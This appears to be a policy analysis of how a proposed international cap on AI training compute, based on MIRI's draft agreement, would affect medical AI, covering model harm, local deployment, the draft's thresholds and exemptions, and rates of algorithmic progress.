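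Two models can have similar average accuracy but cause very different amounts of harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have routine problems and 50 have difficult ones. A below-cap model and a frontier model both handle 98 percent of the routine cases correctly, but the below-cap model gets 60 percent of the difficult cases right and the frontier model gets 75 percent. Their overall accuracy is 96.1 and 96.9 percent, a gap of less than one percentage point. If a mistake in a difficult case does ten times as much harm as one in a routine case, the frontier model causes about a third less harm.

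Evidence that frontier models would give patients better care than below-cap models is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 led the best model under a 10^25 cap by about 12 points on diagnosis in the 20 blood-cancer cases, but DeepSeek-R1, which is under that cap, was one of the safest models in the first NOHARM study. Nobody has shown how often the difference between models would harm patients, and a trial large enough to find out would be hard to run. If a below-cap model reduced treatment failures to 2.0 percent and a frontier model reduced them to 1.8 percent, researchers would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on rare events such as death would require more than 100,000 patients.

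The first view fits today's uses better, because a clinician or patient still decides what to do with the advice. Model strength will matter more if health systems let models act without a person checking each decision, a change Wu and colleagues expect. Removing that check would stop people from ignoring good advice, but also from catching the model's mistakes.

### Small models on local computers

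Some clinics can't use a frontier model. Kim and Yoon note that privacy and security rules often require hospitals to run models on their own computers, which excludes models available only through a company's servers. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

Memory limits these clinics more than a compute cap would. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 21 billion total parameters, which take up roughly 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it can run on a good laptop. The larger one needs about 60 gigabytes and Kimi K2.5 about 500, although developers could have trained all three under a 10^25 FLOP cap. The smaller gpt-oss model would also fit under a 10^24 cap, so a clinic that depends on it would lose little at first. Later small models might improve more slowly, however, if developers had no stronger models to distil.

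Privacy and cost are not always reasons to choose a local model. Penda removed patients' identifying details before sending notes to GPT-4o, and the model cost only $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, which is more than the model cost to run, though not necessarily more than the whole system cost. A model ten times as expensive would have cost more than it saved. A cheap below-cap model could therefore be worth using even if a frontier model gave slightly better advice.

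The need is greatest where doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. But access to care isn't enough, since 60 percent of the deaths that health care could prevent in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. The Nairobi trial took place in urban private clinics with electronic records and a cloud connection, so it provides little evidence about rural clinics using a small model offline.

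The value of a below-cap model also depends on what it replaces. Even the worst model in the July NOHARM results had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing, which may be the alternative where no specialist is available. In the UK, where people could use search engines and the National Health Service website instead, the chatbots made them worse at identifying conditions.

Training a small model on local data may not make it suit local patients better. PreA's developers designed their chatbot with patients and health workers. Before the Chinese trial, they used simulated patients to compare it with a version fine-tuned on conversations from local clinics. The fine-tuned version gave no diagnosis in 30 percent of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39 percent. According to Basu, it had reproduced the shortcomings of the care in its training data.

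## How would the wording of a cap change what medicine loses?

What medicine loses under a cap depends as much on the cap's other clauses as on the compute limit. Under MIRI's draft agreement, doctors and patients would keep the models that existed when it took effect, and developers could still give those models a good deal of medical training. Medicine would lose the better general models that companies would otherwise have built. If governments also withdrew existing models, the loss would begin immediately.

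### What the articles ban and allow

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above a "Strict Post-training Threshold" of 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, but developers must report any larger run before it starts and hand over all training code and data for review. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country can refuse. The inspectors also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list.

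The draft defines post-training unusually broadly. Besides training that follows a model's pretraining, it includes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Meditron's developers described their work as continued pretraining, but the same work on a model that predates the agreement would fall under the 10^23 limit instead of the 10^24 one.

The limits apply to each training run, and the definitions do not specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. A developer might therefore try to split a long medical training programme into several legal runs, though inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones.

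### Medical tuning under these limits

Meditron-70B's medical training took about 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fifth of the post-training limit but twice the reporting threshold, so the run would be legal only with approval. Article V also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. This would apply to the team's 128 A100 chips, which were about as powerful as 40 H100s. On 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, the same training would take about five weeks at 40 percent utilisation.

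The table applies the 6ND formula to Meditron's 46.7 billion training tokens, but with other existing models as the base.

| Existing model | Active parameters | FLOP for the medical training | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 9.0 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
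| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 | Banned |

A university could train Kimi K2.5 on all of Meditron's text without needing permission. Kimi K2.5 is much stronger than Llama 2 70B but uses fewer parameters for each token, so training it on the same text takes less compute. The ban would affect Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that already scores lower than Kimi K2.5 on MedQA. The post-training limit would therefore do little harm to medical developers who start from recent open models.

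It also leaves room for reinforcement learning. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, Kimi K2.5 could generate and train on about 390 billion tokens, or 78 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, before reaching 10^23 FLOP.

Some smaller projects would still need approval. One is Google's tuning of MedGemma's image encoder, which took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, counting the general images in the training mix. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe systems such as image recognition, so a later draft might exempt such encoders.

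Approval could be hardest for hospitals that want to train on patient records instead of published papers. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, a hospital would have to give the agreement's officials supervised access to its data, and officials could reject the run if the hospital refused. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and its notes specifically mention personal health information. A hospital could avoid both reporting and inspection by staying below that threshold, which would let it further train Kimi K2.5 on about 52 billion tokens.

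### The exemption for medical technology

Article IV also says that the agreement's technical body "may authorize specific carveouts", and gives medical technology as an example. An exemption could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The word "may" leaves the decision to officials, and the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

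An exemption for medical models best suits narrow systems such as image encoders, which would rarely reach 10^24 FLOP anyway. Medicine gains more from large general models, because a model learns to interpret a patient's story or explain a risk partly from ordinary text. A developer could call a 10^25 FLOP model medical, but if it had learned from the same broad data as other frontier models, it would probably have many of the same general abilities. Officials would then have to refuse the exemption or allow the kind of model the cap is meant to stop.

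Article VIII, which restricts research, has the same difficulty. Under it, research on applications such as medical diagnosis is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The article restricts better methods for training general-purpose systems, including methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed. A better collection of X-ray labels would clearly be allowed. A new reinforcement learning method that improved diagnosis might also improve reasoning in other fields, and a division of the technical body would have to decide whether to control it, ban it or leave it alone.

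Methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, fall outside the draft's definition of training methods. But the notes to Article VIII extend the research ban to advances in the algorithms that models use while answering. Hospitals could keep using retrieval and panels of models, while research into better general versions of these techniques might become illegal.

### Three versions of a cap

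**Existing models stay in use** under MIRI's version of the cap. Nobody would lose access to a model on the first day, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running their current products in monitored data centres. A hospital with its own eight-chip H100 machine would fall below the 16-chip limit and could run an open model without monitoring.

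The models' knowledge would slowly go out of date as new drugs and guidelines appeared. Retrieval could supply much of the new information, and post-training could add more. A run of 10^23 FLOP could train Kimi K2.5 on about 520 billion tokens, eleven times as many as Meditron's collection contains. Medicine would mainly lose the gains in general ability that larger training runs would have brought.

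Under Article VII, data centre operators would have to switch off their chips if inspectors could not verify that the chips were doing only permitted work. A failure of monitoring could therefore interrupt a medical service even if its model was legal.

If the cap required existing models above it to be withdrawn, medicine would immediately lose whatever advantage those models have over models below the cap. In the blood-cancer test, for example, the best model clearly under 10^24 FLOP scored 18 points below the top model. Developers would also lose the use of the strongest models to train smaller ones, although text those models had already generated might still be available.

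Governments would struggle to enforce a withdrawal. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that the best open models take up only about a terabyte and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues also consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose parameters are already public. The rule would mostly remove products that run on companies' servers, along with open models at hospitals that obeyed the law.

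**A cap of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24** would make no difference on the first day if existing models stay in use, but it would allow better successors. Developers could keep training models with as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, whereas under the lower cap they would have to match those models with roughly a sixth or a seventh of the compute. If existing models above the cap are withdrawn, the higher cap would immediately spare every medical model covered by the earlier compute estimates, as well as the strongest open general models.

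### How quickly better methods could close the gap

Algorithmic progress would let developers under a cap catch up with today's frontier models, provided that research continued. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate its speed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model and relate the score to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*

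Let *k* measure how much capability rises with training compute, and *b* the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers estimate *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and find that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

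The waiting time until a result fits under a cap is

*t* = log(*C*₁ / *C*₂) / log(*r*)

where *C*₁ is the compute the result needs now, *C*₂ is the cap and *r* is the yearly factor. The next table starts from a result that needs 10^26 FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
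|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If progress is sixfold a year from December 2026, developers could match such a model with 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and with 10^24 in mid-2029. At threefold a year, they could do so in early 2029 and early 2031, respectively. The lower cap would therefore delay them by a further one to two years at these rates. If progress stopped, the difference between the caps would be permanent.

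The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues get fourfold a year if they use only the Llama 2 models to estimate *k*, and twentyfold if they use only Llama 3.1. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

Even if developers under a cap caught up with today's frontier and gave patients better models than they have now, these would be worse than the ones patients could have had. Without a cap, the frontier would have kept moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a frontier model now takes 10^26 FLOP and that growth continued for two years, its successor would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,500 times a 10^24 cap instead of 100 times.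 If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers under the cap would then be 4.4 years behind where the frontier would have been, up from 2.6.

### Why medicine may not follow the general rate

The timings assume that progress continues at the same constant rate at every scale of training. They also assume that the result needs 10^26 FLOP with today's best methods. If the original developer used more compute than necessary, the wait would be shorter.

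Nobody appears to have measured a separate rate for medicine. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where training models to reason has brought large gains. Much of medicine depends instead on facts that better reasoning can't supply, such as drug doses and diagnosis codes.

A single capability score also can't show differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test with images, than expected from their score. A rate that mostly reflects progress in coding or mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a small model could read a CT scan.

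The general rate looks about right for exam questions. The earlier comparison of GPT-4 with gpt-oss-20b on MedQA implied a rate of nearly sixfold a year, although the two scores came from different tests. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the rate could be different for the many small medical models that depend on distillation.

### Would research continue under a cap?

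A limit on training compute would also limit experiments, and so might slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, Barnett added up the compute used in the original researchers' published experiments.

Most of the 36 advances needed little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the advances used negligible compute, often because they made the same calculation run faster, which could be shown without a long training run. A compute cap at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the advances, as would a limit of eight H100 chips per developer. Barnett concludes that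 compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

MIRI's 10^24 limit would restrict this kind of research even less, because it applies to single runs rather than to everything a laboratory does. The transformer experiments would not have needed approval.

The count could understate or overstate how much a cap would slow research. It omits failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each advance took more compute than the count shows. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The study also weights all 36 advances equally, though the half that a strict cap would have blocked may have contributed more than half of the gains. The compute used for a typical advance has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median could reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Caps might therefore slow research more in future than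 they would have in the past.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the short waiting times. It argues that many apparent gains in efficiency came from the growth of training runs. A new design can save little compute in a small run but a great deal in a large one, so methods appear to improve every year as developers move to larger runs, even if nobody invents anything new. Under a cap, runs would stop growing, and so would this part of the progress.

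Barnett's study suggests that researchers could still invent new methods under a cap, but if this second argument is right, those methods might save less compute than past trends imply. Some progress at a fixed scale is possible, since GLM-5 improved on Llama 3.1 70B with nearly equal compute. But the sixfold rate is probably too optimistic if every training run is capped.

### Continued research or a freeze

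Advances that make small medical models better also weaken the cap. If a medical result that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs only 10^24 in 2.6 years, a dangerous ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today could also be possible under the cap by about then. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

A government could instead let research continue and lower the cap to match. If research cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and to 2.8 × 10^22 after two. New general models would then need less compute to train but perform no better, so medicine would gain little from the research.

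The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. At the slower threefold rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to eight in under eight months. Soon after that, hospitals with eight-chip machines would need monitoring to run models they already owned.

Scher and colleagues choose to restrict general research, and they expect the halt might have to last for decades. Medical tuning, better medical data and retrieval could still improve care meanwhile. But newer general models have often brought larger gains than medical training has, and the restriction would stop most of the gains from new general models. The loss would grow each year the agreement lasted.

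AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would instead make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the frontier, while delaying superintelligence until 2040. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that countries would see one another's work and could agree to ban the parts they considered dangerous. Medical developers would benefit because a university could use the same efficient training methods as the richest companies.

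Publishing efficient methods is safe only if nobody can use them to train a dangerous model in secret. backslashN points out that *Plan A* relies on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to train one. Monitoring them all gets harder as it becomes easier to train a strong medical model on modest hardware.

### Where to set the line

The strongest objection to a 10^24 FLOP cap is that it would ban models nobody considers a catastrophic risk. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b probably took more compute than that to train, and both do well on medical tests. MIRI concedes that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". A higher cap would also be easier to enforce, because a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000.

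MIRI replies that a limit set too high could be disastrous, and that "nobody knows" how high is too high. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not the loss at which a model could automate AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake. Barnett adds that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

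This is a good argument for caution, but not for 10^24 in particular. The same uncertainty could justify a cap of 10^23, or 10^25 with stricter monitoring. The choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is at each level and how much the lost benefits are worth, and MIRI doesn't estimate the medical part of those benefits.

A 10^24 FLOP cap would be less severe than it looks, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the one or two years before an agreement took effect. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a model about as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At sixfold a year, it would match one that takes 3.6 × 10^25. By the time the cap applied, developers could probably train models at least close to the best open models of early 2026.

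If the initial cap proved too strict for medicine, it might not be corrected quickly. The head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. There is no similarly fast way to loosen them, and the United States or China could veto any increase.
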